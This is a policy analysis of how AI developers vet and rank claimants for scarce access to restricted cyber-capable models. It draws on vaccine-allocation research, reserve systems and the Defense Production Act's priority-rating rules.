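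Anthropic's policy on Mythos has moved along this range, from close to deny by default in April to taking applications from individual researchers by October. OpenAI began with managed access. The strict approach limits misuse, but it can create an "offensive overhang", in which hostile states develop or steal similar abilities while most defenders have never used them. It also holds down demand, so outsiders may struggle to tell whether a developer is being careful or is short of servers.

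The same framework sorts defenders by two qualities. Criticality is how much damage would follow if the organisation failed. Maturity combines the security of its own systems with its ability to adopt AI tools. Three types of defender result:

- *Keystone defenders* score high on both. They include operating system makers, cloud providers, large security vendors, and government bodies such as CISA and the NSA.
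- *Low-maturity critical actors* are essential but poorly equipped, like many power and water companies.
- *Lower-criticality force multipliers*, such as independent researchers and universities, run nothing essential but can find and report flaws in systems that others depend on.

The first two types have priority over force multipliers, who would also be among the first to lose access if a new model were sharply more dangerous. The framework treats every claimant's maturity as one quality, but a claimant can be good at fixing flaws quickly and bad at securing its accounts, or the reverse. An open-source maintainer who can fix a flaw within the hour may still keep a password on an unprotected laptop, and needs a hardware security key. A bank with excellent account security may take months to install a patch, in which case it needs more engineers before it needs more tokens.

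For low-maturity critical actors, the framework recommends working through their suppliers, such as the firms that build industrial controllers or monitor power companies' networks. Vetting rules make this harder. OpenAI does not let ordinary approved users apply the programme to their customers' systems and refers them to a separate partner scheme. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service that a firm offers. A security firm's staff may use the model for a client if the client sees only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers write their own prompts.

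### How the developers check a claim

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Daybreak both sort applicants into tiers. The table shows the rules as they stand in early December 2026.

| Tier | Typical work | Who may apply | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default cap on users |
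| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Testing power grids, flight systems or interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Code review, malware analysis, incident response | Organisations and individuals | Standard safeguards stay on for the GPT-6.2 models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced security testing and vulnerability research | Organisations | GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

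Many applicants don't need any of these. Anthropic tells them that its public models already review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts. Its tiers also cover the Opus and Sonnet models, so approved users can often use those instead of Mythos.

To apply for Defense Access, an individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation gives its legal name and registration number. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Organisations must also declare that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys, the codes that let software call the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December they will need a phishing-resistant login method, and Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys.

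Red Team Access requires evidence of skill as well as identity. A company's in-house team must name its leader, confirm that someone with authority approves each test, and document the company's security programme, for example with a current ISO 27001 certificate. The team must also provide examples of its own work or its members' professional certificates. A testing firm needs only one piece of evidence to be considered, such as credit for a recent entry in the public catalogue of known flaws. All applicants must declare that they run background checks, control their staff's devices and restrict outgoing network traffic.

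Anthropic reviews each application for Specialized Access in depth with the US government and sets no target date. Applicants must explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. This is the only tier that requires them to show that a lower level of access isn't enough, and that test is useful when capacity is short. A company doesn't qualify just because it runs a power grid, since Defense Access suits most operators.

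OpenAI weighs an applicant's identity, risk and intended use, along with its "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Individuals applying for Blue must be at least 18, live in a supported region, hold a paid plan and register a physical security key, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide. Organisations with access to GPT-6 Cyber can call it only from approved internet addresses. OpenAI has tightened its rules as its models have improved. Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but they need Red to get fewer refusals from GPT-6.2 Sol.

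Monitoring continues after approval. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' prompts and answers for 30 days by default and uses automated systems to search them for harmful use. A user who has passed every check can still turn malicious or lose control of an account, and the record may be the only way to find out. But the record also lists weaknesses the user may not have fixed. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that companies objected, and that in September Anthropic promised a system that would run the checks while the data stayed under the customer's control. The system isn't yet generally available. Until it is, eligible customers who already had an exemption from data storage can keep that exemption for Mythos 5.2.

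These checks work better for safety than for rationing. Under the published requirements, applicants don't have to state how many tokens they expect to use or how quickly they repair the flaws they find. A company with Defense Access can add as many employees as it likes. A developer could therefore approve 500 careful organisations and learn only afterwards that their combined requests were several times what its servers could handle.

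### The risk that comes with each admission

Approving only a few organisations does not by itself keep a model safe, as the forum group's entry into Mythos in April showed. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out that security depends on every partner, the developer's own systems, and the contractors who help run the model.

Suppose, for illustration, that the developer and its contractors have a 5% chance of letting an intruder in during a year, and each partner has a 1% chance. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one break-in with *n* partners is 1 − 0.95 × 0.99^*n*. That is 43% for 50 partners, 72% for 120 and 87% for 200. If better account security cuts each partner's risk to 0.1%, the figure for 200 partners drops to 22%, about half the figure for 50 partners at 1% each. On these assumptions, strict login rules reduce the risk more than a short membership list does.

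Some partners are easier to breach than others, and attackers will look for the weakest. One flaw in a shared cloud service could also expose many partners at once. The harm depends on what the intruder takes. Someone with a stolen login can use the model until the developer notices and closes the account, while someone with a copy of the weights can run it indefinitely. Partners use the model remotely, so admitting one mainly adds to the risk of stolen logins. Anthropic limits that risk in the upper tiers by capping the number of users. Every administrator counts towards the cap, and an organisation that exceeds it loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit.

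The benefit of admitting an applicant therefore has to justify both the tokens and the added exposure. It probably does for a software maker whose repairs reach a billion devices, but it may not for a small firm that would run the same scans as its security vendor, since the vendor could share the results.

### Does vetting favour large customers?

Critics argue that the programmes reward organisations that were already rich and well connected. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt found that federal agencies and infrastructure operators were less involved than large technology companies. Axios observed that AI companies now help decide which security firms can compete, and that selective access lets them make money from models they consider too dangerous to sell openly. The Stimson Center warns that control over AI will be concentrated in a few companies and government agencies. It accepts that temporarily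 restricting Mythos may have been right, but wants more money spent on making systems resilient, partly because it expects openly available models to catch up within a year.

In April, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to avoid "arbitrarily deciding who gets access for legitimate use and who doesn't", and that defenders "large and small" should qualify through identity checks and other objective criteria. Its first participants ranged from open-source security teams to large enterprises, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* reports that the company opposes limiting such models to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI also tells customers that buying a contract doesn't guarantee admission.

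Anthropic says it aims to get these abilities to defenders "as widely as we responsibly can". In June it named infrastructure providers, open-source maintainers and safety testers as its next priorities. A small testing firm without the usual credentials can still apply if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can show recent work for a client. Applicants for a higher tier who qualify for a lower one get the lower one while they wait.

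These replies are fairly convincing for the lower tiers, since an independent researcher with a passport and a security key can now apply to either company. The criticism is stronger for the upper tiers. Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members into Specialized Access without asking them to qualify again for its current models, while new applicants face a review with no deadline. OpenAI doesn't take individual applications for Red, though it has made some exceptions.

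Objective criteria also help an applicant less if nobody will explain the result. When an individual fails OpenAI's identity check, support staff can't overturn the result or describe the checks behind it. After a technical error on its side, OpenAI removed some individuals from Blue and told them to reapply, without promising approval. A large company can raise such a problem with its account manager, but a lone researcher can only submit a support form.

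A repair to Windows also protects small businesses, so including large companies in the first group does not by itself prove favouritism. The developers could make a better case by publishing how many applicants of each size they approve and reject, how long each group waits, and how many tokens each receives.

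## Ranking the claimants: methods from vaccine allocation

Vetting gives a developer a list of approved claimants, but someone must still decide whose requests to serve first if the total exceeds server capacity. US health officials faced a similar decision in 2020, when they expected COVID-19 vaccines to arrive a few million courses at a time. Their advisers wrote down criteria, researchers tested the resulting priorities in simulations, and states tried several compromises between rival groups. Much of this carries over to restricted AI models, though tokens differ from vaccine doses in ways that change some of the conclusions.

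### How US advisers ranked people

In the summer of 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, and the National Institutes of Health asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to plan for the shortage. The advisers assumed a first supply of 10 to 15 million courses, enough for 3 to 5% of the population. In the National Academies' *Framework for Equitable Allocation of COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020), they ranked groups of people by four risks:

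- the risk of catching the virus
- the risk of serious illness or death after catching it
- the risk to society if the person fell ill, judged by how many others depended on their work
- the risk of passing the virus on

The committee used these risks to sort the population into phases. Phase 1a, about 5% of Americans, covered first responders and health workers in contact with patients. Phase 1b, another 10%, covered people with two or more serious medical conditions and older people in nursing homes or crowded housing. Phase 2, another 30 to 35%, covered teachers, food and transport workers, people at moderately higher risk and the remaining older adults. Children and young adults came in phase 3, and everyone else in phase 4. Groups in the same phase had equal priority, and the committee accepted a lottery if supplies ran out partway through a group.

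The committee decided against scoring each person because it had no data on individual risks and thought such scores impractical for delivering millions of courses quickly. Instead, it rated the typical member of each group. It also took people's existing precautions as given, without asking whether they or their employers could do more. A developer that ranks power companies by risk would face a harder version of that question, because a company that has neglected its security for years is probably in the most danger, and giving it priority rewards the neglect.

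The early phases aimed to prevent deaths, and the later ones to slow the spread. Death is irreversible, whereas a country can recover at least partly from a recession or a term of online teaching. Preventing severe illness also keeps hospitals working for everyone else. Slowing the spread requires vaccinating a large part of the population, and the first supply was too small for that. The trials also had not tested whether the vaccines stopped people from passing the virus on.

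### Protecting the vulnerable or slowing the spread

A vaccination campaign can protect frail people by vaccinating them or by vaccinating the people most likely to infect them. Bubar, Reinholt and colleagues (2021), in *Model-informed COVID-19 vaccine prioritization strategies by age and serostatus*, compared the two approaches in a simulated epidemic. Their model divided the population by age and moved people through four states: susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered. Age affected how many contacts people had, how easily they caught the virus and how likely they were to die.

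The simulated campaign vaccinated 0.2% of the population a day until the supply ran out, and the researchers varied the supply from 1% to 50% of the population. The vaccine was 90% effective, and at most 70% of any age group would accept it. The researchers compared five choices of whom to vaccinate first: people under 20, adults aged 20 to 49, all adults, adults over 60, and everyone at once. After covering the first group, the campaign offered vaccine to all ages. Each simulation ran for a year.

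The best choice for preventing deaths depended on how fast the virus spread, as measured by the basic reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. Vaccinating the over-60s first prevented the most deaths when that number was 1.3 or above, but starting with adults aged 20 to 49 prevented more when it was 1.2 or below. Vaccinating the younger group first minimised infections at every rate of spread tested.

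A fast epidemic reaches most older people before a gradual campaign among the young can slow it, so older people need the vaccine themselves. In a slow epidemic, vaccinating the young has time to protect older people indirectly. Vaccinating at least 0.75% of the population a day, nearly four times the standard pace, could also make it better to prioritise younger adults when the virus was spreading quickly. In a slow epidemic, however, faster vaccination sometimes made it better to prioritise older people.

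Starting with younger adults sometimes saved more lives, but only by a small margin, so Bubar and colleagues concluded that vaccinating older people first was the best or nearly the best way to prevent deaths under almost any plausible conditions. Their model distinguishes people only by age, so it cannot rank a nurse against a retired teacher, and it assumes that people mix as they did before the pandemic. Other models give similar results for age, but *Targeted COVID-19 Vaccination (TAV-COVID) Considering Limited Vaccination Capacities* compares several and finds less agreement about where people with existing illnesses belong in the queue.

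### What the US rollout showed about detailed lists

The CDC's phases differed somewhat from the National Academies' plan. The CDC put health workers and residents of long-term care homes first, then front-line essential workers and people aged 75 or over. The third group was other essential workers, people aged 65 to 74 and younger adults with high-risk conditions, and the last was healthy younger adults.

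Islam, Oraby and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the United States COVID-19 vaccine allocation strategy*, tested how much a better priority list would have helped. They split the population into 17 groups by age, job, health and living conditions, which can be sorted into four phases in about 17 billion ways. They discarded the plainly inferior options, such as any that vaccinated healthy people before people of the same age and job who had existing illnesses, and simulated the remaining 17.5 million using the actual speed of the US rollout.

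Under the CDC's list, 652,000 people died by the end of 2021, only about 1,200 (0.19%) more than under the best list. The CDC's list also led to 4% more cases than the list that minimised cases. Under the list that minimised infections, there were roughly 44,000 (6.7%) more deaths than under the best list. A rollout without phases also did poorly. A rough list aimed at the right goal can therefore do almost as well as a perfect one, and much better than a precise list aimed at a different goal.

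Refusals affected the number of deaths more than the fine details of the list did. The figure of 652,000 deaths is based on 30% of people refusing the vaccine. If nobody had refused, the same list would have led to about 580,000 deaths. The difference of 72,000 is nearly sixty times the number of lives the perfect list would have saved. For restricted AI models, the equivalent of a refusal is a claimant that receives tokens but doesn't repair what it finds.

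The National Academies' advisers also valued speed over precision in dividing doses among the states. They suggested shares based on population, because the differences between states did not justify the delay of tailoring each share. The exception was a federal reserve of around 10% for places with special needs or sudden outbreaks.

Vague rules can cause delays too. During the 2004 flu vaccine shortage, the CDC's guidance was so general that local clinics had no standards to apply when their supplies ran short. Massachusetts nevertheless threatened to fine or imprison anyone who broke the rules. In April 2020 the same state published a precise points table for rationing ventilators, then added that essential workers should get "heightened priority" without saying how much. A developer could make the same mistake by promising priority to "critical infrastructure" and leaving its staff to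 decide whether that includes shopping centres, as it does under the US government's broad definition.

### Ranking by reach or by consequence

Ranking claimants for a restricted model involves a similar choice. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) propose two ways to decide which defenders need help first. Ranking by *reach* favours organisations that can protect many others at once, such as cloud companies and firms that run security for other businesses. Ranking by *consequence* favours those whose failure would do the most damage, such as operators of energy, water, transport and communications systems, and parts of the defence industry.

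The four vaccine criteria have rough equivalents in cybersecurity:

| Vaccine criterion | Equivalent for a claimant | Who ranks high |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of infection | How exposed its systems are, and how many attackers want to get in | Hospitals, banks, makers of remote-access equipment |
| Risk of death | How much damage a break-in would do, and how long recovery would take | Water plants, railways |
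| Risk to society | How many people depend on its service | Power and telephone networks |
| Risk of transmission | How many other systems a flaw in its products would expose | Makers of operating systems and shared code |

Consequence combines the second and third rows, and reach is the fourth. Each has its own ranking. For consequence, Ee and Kraprayoon would start from the US government's list of essential functions, such as supplying water and transmitting electricity, and ask how long each would take to restore. A well-protected part of the power grid might be back within hours, while a damaged water plant or rail line could take days. This applies the National Academies' point about irreversible harm. Among military systems, they put those that control nuclear weapons first, and they warn planners not to overlook civilian ports, which the armed forces need to move troops and equipment.

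For reach, they point to products that many sectors share. Attackers slipped malicious code into LiteLLM, a free software package that many AI tools rely on, and collected passwords and keys from anyone who installed it. The four most commonly exploited flaws of 2024 were all in devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways. The hacking group Volt Typhoon entered a wide range of critical US networks through flaws in equipment from Fortinet, Ivanti and Cisco. Chips would come next if capacity allowed. Flaws in them are rare, but the affected machines can stay in use for decades.

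These cases show that the two rankings overlap. A token that helps Fortinet find a flaw in its firewall also protects a water company that uses the firewall. Repairing the firewall is like vaccinating the young adults who spread the virus. The repair protects the water company indirectly, and only after the company installs the update. Examining the water company's own network is like vaccinating the over-60s. By the reasoning behind Bubar and colleagues' results, the more time defenders have before attackers catch up, the more weight reach should get relative to consequence.

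### Absorptive capacity and the attackers' lag

Priority access does little for claimants that can't act on their findings, and infrastructure operators often can't. According to *SoK*, a review of AI risks to infrastructure by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), these operators have few opportunities to test changes on equipment that is old and always running. Hospitals, utilities and port authorities, which Ee and Kraprayoon call "trailing-edge organizations", also have to compete for security staff with banks that pay more.

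Governments can help these organisations catch up. A US health research agency is spending over $40 million on tools that find and repair flaws in hospital systems, which one team will test on simulated hospitals. Ee and Kraprayoon also suggest sending engineers to work inside such organisations. Until such help arrives, a developer could rank a hospital high for consequence and still give it a small allowance.

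Help for software makers can also add to the operators' work. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported on 3 November that large vendors were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Every organisation that uses those products has to test the updates before installing them. Mistakes at this stage can cause serious disruption, as in 2024, when a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. If a developer gives most of its tokens to vendors, the power companies downstream may therefore fall further behind.

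Time also affects the ranking, because attackers eventually get similar models. Openly downloadable models have trailed the best restricted ones by about eight months, according to Ee and Kraprayoon. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, so on that trend its abilities would become widely available in early December. Those of Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, would follow around July 2027. These dates are rough, because the past average may not hold and a hostile state could shorten the lag by stealing a model or by training its own on a restricted model's answers.

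Evidence from Britain suggests that attackers are already using the AI tools available to them. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), Martin reported on 24 November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The centre blamed widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to commercial models without permission. Early in November, officials had not seen the exploitation of flaws rise to match the number that vendors were discovering.

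These warnings don't show that the head start is over. The agency noted that attackers were exploiting known weaknesses and that their tools gave them no new abilities, though they were working faster, more cheaply and more persistently. An organisation that hasn't installed last year's patches is therefore in more immediate danger from an old flaw than from one that only Mythos can find, and a ranking for Mythos should take account of that.

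The lag and absorptive capacity together determine whether a defender can patch a flaw before attackers can find it. Suppose a power company can update its grid controllers only during one shutdown a year, which is equally likely to fall in any month, and needs two months to test a patch. If attackers will be able to find the same flaw in eight months, the shutdown must fall between the second month and the eighth, and the chance of that is 50%. If the attackers are four months behind, the chance drops to 17%. A browser maker that takes a month to write a patch and another to deliver it automatically finishes in time in both cases.

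A shorter lag therefore makes searching the controllers for flaws less valuable, even though the power company needs protection more urgently. The company could use its tokens for work that doesn't require a shutdown, such as finding forgotten remote logins or checking which machines the internet can reach. In a ranking by reach, software that updates itself also keeps its high place, while industrial equipment that customers update once a year falls.

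Ee and Kraprayoon compare a wasted head start with China's experience of the pandemic. China stamped out the virus early and let people travel freely within the country for two years. In that time it vaccinated too few of its older people, with vaccines weaker than the best Western ones, and a wave of deaths followed when the restrictions ended. Restricting a model can likewise give defenders time that they fail to use.

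### Setting slots aside

Ranking all claimants on a single list requires deciding whether a cloud company matters more than a water company, and there may be no common scale for comparing them. Planners faced the same difficulty with ventilators before the pandemic. Officials in Minnesota and New York considered putting health workers first but dropped the idea, because a single list would have given the workers priority for every ventilator, and in a severe shortage they might have taken them all.

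*Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments* (Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues, 2020) proposed a reserve system to avoid this. Officials divide the supply into categories, decide how many units each gets, and rank people separately within each category. For example, they could give health workers priority for 20% of the ventilators and treat everyone alike for the rest.

The order in which officials fill the categories also matters, because some people qualify for more than one. Suppose a developer has 10 places in an access programme and reserves four for utilities. The developer ranks the 12 organisations that apply, and the utilities come 1st, 2nd, 9th, 10th, 11th and 12th.

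| Method | Utilities admitted | Others admitted | Turned away |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list, no reserve | 4 (ranks 1, 2, 9, 10) | 6 (ranks 3 to 8) | 11, 12 |
| Reserved places filled first | 4 (ranks 1, 2, 9, 10) | 6 (ranks 3 to 8) | 11, 12 |
| Open places filled first | 6 (ranks 1, 2, 9 to 12) | 4 (ranks 3 to 6) | 7, 8 |

If the developer fills the open places first, utilities 1 and 2 win two of the six open places on merit, and the four reserved places go to the other four utilities. If it fills the reserved places first, utilities 1, 2, 9 and 10 take them, and organisations 3 to 8 fill the open places. This second result is the same as having no reserve, so the developer could truthfully announce that it had set aside 40% of its places for utilities without admitting any extra utilities.

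The effect is similar on a larger scale. Pathak, Persad and colleagues (2022), in *Reserve System Design for Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in a Pandemic*, imagine 100 intensive-care beds, 20 of them reserved for essential medical staff. Eighty staff and 120 other patients need a bed, and the two groups are equally likely to benefit. Filling the open beds first gives staff 52 beds, while filling the reserved beds first gives them 40, the same as with no reserve.

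The right order depends on the purpose of the reserve. Filling the reserved units first sets a minimum, which suits a group that only needs protection against being left out. Filling them last adds to whatever the group wins in open competition, which suits a group that deserves extra help. States used both methods for vaccines. Massachusetts reserved 20% of its supply for hard-hit communities and filled that share last, while Connecticut reserved 25% for vulnerable communities as a minimum. A developer that creates a reserve for utilities usually wants them to have more than they would get on merit, in which case it should fill the unreserved units first.

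When a claimant qualifies for two reserves, the order in which they are filled can change who gets a place. Suppose a developer has one place for government bodies and one for hospitals, and three applicants: a military hospital, which ranks first in both categories, a civilian hospital and a tax office. If the developer fills the government place first, the military hospital takes it, and the civilian hospital gets the other. If it fills the hospital place first, the military hospital takes that one, and the tax office gets the government place. In general, filling one reserve first can help, but never harm, claimants that qualify only for the other, according to *Overlapping Reserves without a Common Priority* (2026), a study that applies the idea to school admissions in Chile.

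More categories make the results harder to predict. Pathak and colleagues proved that filling a group's reserve earlier can't increase the number of its members who get a unit, provided the system has at most five categories and gives each person special treatment in no more than one. They also found an exception with six categories and seven patients, in which filling the reserve earlier raised the group's total from two patients to three. Washington, DC, divided its vaccine supply in March 2021 among combinations of age, health, job and postcode. A developer that reserved places for every sector and country would have trouble predicting the effect of its rules.

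It would also have to decide what happens to unused places. In a *hard* reserve, only members of the favoured group may take them, while a *soft* reserve gives the group first choice and lets others use what remains. A soft reserve suits computing better because unused capacity can't be saved for the next day. If utilities use a third of their reserve overnight, software makers can run long scans on the rest.

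Reserves are easy to check if the developer publishes the results. Pathak and colleagues showed that one cutoff per category, the rank of the last claimant admitted, can sum up any allocation that meets three conditions: only eligible claimants get units, no unit stays idle while an eligible claimant is waiting, and nobody loses a unit to someone ranked lower in the same category. A rejected hospital could compare its rank with the published cutoff to see whether the developer had followed its rules. Chicago's selective high schools already announce cutoffs.

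Some health officials combined reserves with lotteries. Sönmez's *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) describes how a hospital group in Pennsylvania allocated the antiviral drug remdesivir in May 2020 by a weighted lottery, with categories for essential workers and hard-hit areas. A lottery makes sense when two patients have equal claims to one course of treatment, but a developer can usually divide tokens between claimants.

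### Where the comparison with vaccines fails

A vaccine dose mainly protects the person who receives it, while repairing a flaw in shared software protects everyone who installs the patch. This weakens the case for putting consequence first. The National Academies' advisers left slowing transmission until later, partly because it required vaccinating a large share of the population and partly because nobody knew whether the vaccines would slow it. A software maker can protect millions of machines with one patch and can often count how many have installed it. Reach should therefore rank higher as a criterion for AI access than transmission did for vaccines.

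It also means that the developer should rank pieces of software as well as organisations. If ten banks use the same open-source library, scanning it separately for each may waste most of the tokens. Bubar and colleagues studied similar waste in vaccination, and found that testing people for antibodies and keeping doses for those who had none prevented considerably more deaths where many people had already been infected. The developer can record which versions of which programs its partners have already examined and direct new requests elsewhere, if the partners agree to share this information.

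When a patch comes out, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program, work out what changed, and attack those who haven't updated. A hospital that is slow to update may therefore be in more danger the day after the release, whereas an unvaccinated person is usually safer when the neighbours get vaccinated. Attackers, unlike viruses, also choose their targets. If the largest software companies become much harder to break into, criminals will look for easier victims among the trailing-edge organisations, many of which stayed safe because few attackers had time for them. Both points favour reserving some capacity for operators and coordinating patch releases with them.

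Tokens also divide more finely than doses. The first vaccine supply could cover only about a quarter of the 54 million Americans aged 65 or over, so putting them first meant almost everyone else had to wait. In the simplified case with 10 billion tokens a day, the power company could act only on the findings from half a billion. Putting it first would use 5% of the capacity and barely delay the software firm, so the conflict between reach and consequence is often much smaller for tokens than for doses.

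Because tokens are divisible, a developer can rank each extra block of tokens instead of each claimant. A claimant should not get later blocks just because it deserved the first. Suppose that one day's first billion tokens would let the software firm find and repair 50 serious flaws, the second billion 20, the third eight and the fourth three. The power company would repair 15 with its first billion and two with its second. If the developer has 4 billion tokens and gives them all to the higher-ranked software firm, 81 flaws are repaired. If it moves the last billion to the power company, the total is 93. A developer that cared about how serious each flaw's consequences were would have to count some repairs more heavily than others.

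These marginal benefits are hard to estimate before anyone has run a scan, and claimants have reason to exaggerate them. But an early mistake is easier to correct with tokens than with vaccines, because nobody can take back a dose. A developer can start with rough groups, as the CDC did, then compare the repairs each claimant made in its first month with the tokens it used, and reassign the unproductive part of its allowance.

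## Putting government orders first: defence priority ratings

A developer can rank claimants by the good they would do, but the US government doesn't have to accept the ranking. Under Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950, officials can attach a priority rating to an order, and the supplier must then fill it ahead of ordinary orders. Officials don't have to show that the product is scarce, or that the order will do more good than the ones it displaces. Aircraft and missile makers routinely handle such orders, but it is less certain how well the law applies to server time. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the same law to get more from Anthropic than priority over other customers.

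### Two powers in one law

Congress passed the Act to equip the country for the Korean War. Three of its original seven titles survive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Title III provides money to expand production, and Title VII includes powers to demand information from companies and block certain transactions. Title I lets the President direct how firms use their existing capacity.

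Title I gives the President two powers. The *priorities* power lets the President put some contracts ahead of others and, to make that effective, require a firm to accept them. According to the text on the government's govinfo site, this requirement can apply to "any person he finds to be capable of their performance". The *allocations* power lets the President divide up materials, services and facilities directly, on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defence.

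The priorities power would let an agency go ahead of an AI developer's other customers to get the same product they do. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, calls this authority well established and notes that agencies already use it to buy software and IT services. The allocations power is much broader, and courts have hardly tested it.

The Commerce Department runs most of the system through the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS), a set of federal regulations. Other departments handle food, energy, health supplies, civil transport and water. Commerce covers everything else, which would include computing.

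### Who may rate an order

Before an authorised agency can rate orders for a programme, the Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security must determine in writing that the programme promotes national defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), the Commerce office in charge of DPAS, lists five authorised agencies: the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, and the General Services Administration, which buys goods for much of the government. The NSA can therefore seek a rating through the Department of Defense, and CISA through Homeland Security.

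The legal definition of "national defence" extends beyond the armed forces to energy production, homeland security, space, emergency preparedness, and the protection and repair of critical infrastructure. A scan of a water company's network could qualify. But the company can't rate its own order just because its work is important. It needs either a rated order from a customer or permission from Commerce or one of the five agencies. Requests involving critical infrastructure go to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of Homeland Security.

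There are two levels of rating. A DO order takes precedence over all unrated orders, and a DX order takes precedence over both DO and unrated orders. Each rating also carries a programme code, such as A1 for military aircraft or A7 for defence electronics, but the code does not affect priority. Commerce can also issue a directive that overrides even a DX order.

A rated order must give a delivery date, and "immediately" or "as soon as possible" doesn't count as one. This is awkward for AI services, whose customers usually buy access and send requests when they like. The DPAS rule for open-ended contracts might solve the problem, because the rating takes effect when the supplier receives each dated purchase order under the contract. For example, an agency with a Mythos contract could order a certain number of tokens for 14 December and have priority for that amount on that day.

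### Accepting and refusing

A supplier that receives a rated order must normally accept it, even if it has already sold the capacity to someone else. It can't charge more or set worse terms than it does for comparable customers. It has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order. In an emergency, the agency can shorten the deadline to 12 hours for an imminent hazard, or six hours for one that has already occurred. A severe cyberattack on the power grid might qualify as such a hazard.

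A supplier must refuse a rated order that it can't fill by the requested date, but it must offer the earliest date it can manage. It must also refuse a DO order that would delay rated orders it has already accepted, or a DX order that would delay DX orders it has already accepted. It may not refuse a rated order because of its contracts with unrated customers.

Unless Commerce directs otherwise, a supplier may also refuse in several other cases, some of which bear directly on restricted models:

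- The buyer won't meet the supplier's usual terms of sale. An AI developer could argue that these include its identity checks, security rules and monitoring, so a rating would move an agency up the queue without excusing it from vetting.
- The supplier doesn't sell the product or perform the service.
- The supplier makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years. This could protect a model that a developer uses internally but has never sold. If it has sold some, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity, or the share of production, that it sold over those two years.
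- A buyer other than the government makes the item itself. A defence contractor that runs a comparable model of its own might not be able to demand a rival's.

### A day's capacity under two ratings

Suppose a provider can produce 100 units of inference a day and has sold 80 to ordinary customers without ratings. A DO order arrives for 50 units a day, then a DX order for 40, and later another DX order for 30.

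| Event | DX users | DO user | Ordinary customers | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any rated order | 0 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| DO order for 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| DX order for 40 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| DX order for 30 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The provider fills the DO order with the 20 idle units and 30 from ordinary customers. The 40 units for the DX order also come from ordinary customers, because the provider has to delay the DO user only if it can't serve both. By the last row it can't serve both, so it takes the remaining 10 units from ordinary customers and 20 from the DO user, whom it must notify at once, with reasons and a new date. If a second DO order, for 20 units a day, had arrived when ordinary customers had only 10 units left, the provider would have had to refuse it for those days and offer a later date.

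Delivery dates affect these results because DPAS requires a supplier to change its schedule only when it would otherwise miss the date. Suppose the first agency needs 140 units and can wait a week. The provider can fill the order with the 20 units that sit idle each day, without displacing other customers. If the agency insists on 50 units a day, it finishes in three days but displaces 30 units a day for most of that time. The rules forbid agencies from using ratings to get more than they need, or to get it sooner than they need it. An agency whose engineers can check only 20 units' worth of findings a day would have trouble justifying an order for 50. This is the closest the system comes to a test of absorptive capacity, although the agency makes the first judgment of its own need.

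The system doesn't specify which of the provider's ordinary customers should lose their 30 units. A hospital software company and someone writing a school essay are both unrated. A developer can apply its own ranking to the remaining capacity and cut the essay writer's access first.

It is less clear how the scheduling rules apply to the developer's own research, because they compare orders with one another and a training run isn't an order. A developer that used most of its machines for research might try to fill a rated order entirely with capacity taken from its customers. If that left it unable to deliver on time, Commerce could argue that the duty to schedule operations around the delivery date also covers research machines. Anthropic spends most of its compute money on research and development, so whether the duty covers those machines would matter more to its customers than whether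 an order is rated DO or DX.

### Passing the rating along

A firm with a rated order must use the same rating when it buys what it needs to fill the order. In the official example, a company with a DO-A3 order for a navigation system must use DO-A3 to buy the semiconductors, and its suppliers must do the same. The rating is optional on purchases below $125,000 if the goods will arrive in time without it.

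An AI developer that rents servers could pass an agency's priority rating on to its cloud provider, which might then have to displace other customers, such as a bank running its payment system or another AI developer that has never dealt with the agency. A priority rating on an order for Mythos could therefore affect companies that are not Anthropic's customers.

But a firm can't use a rating to buy production equipment or expand its plant without specific permission. Renting 1,000 chips for a month to run an agency's scans looks like an ordinary purchased service. Buying them for a permanent new data centre looks like expansion, so the developer would need that permission, even though only buying would add chips to the national supply.

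### Claims by displaced customers

A customer who loses capacity to a rated order may have a contract promising that capacity. Section 707 of the Act protects the supplier from liability for damages that result directly or indirectly from complying, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

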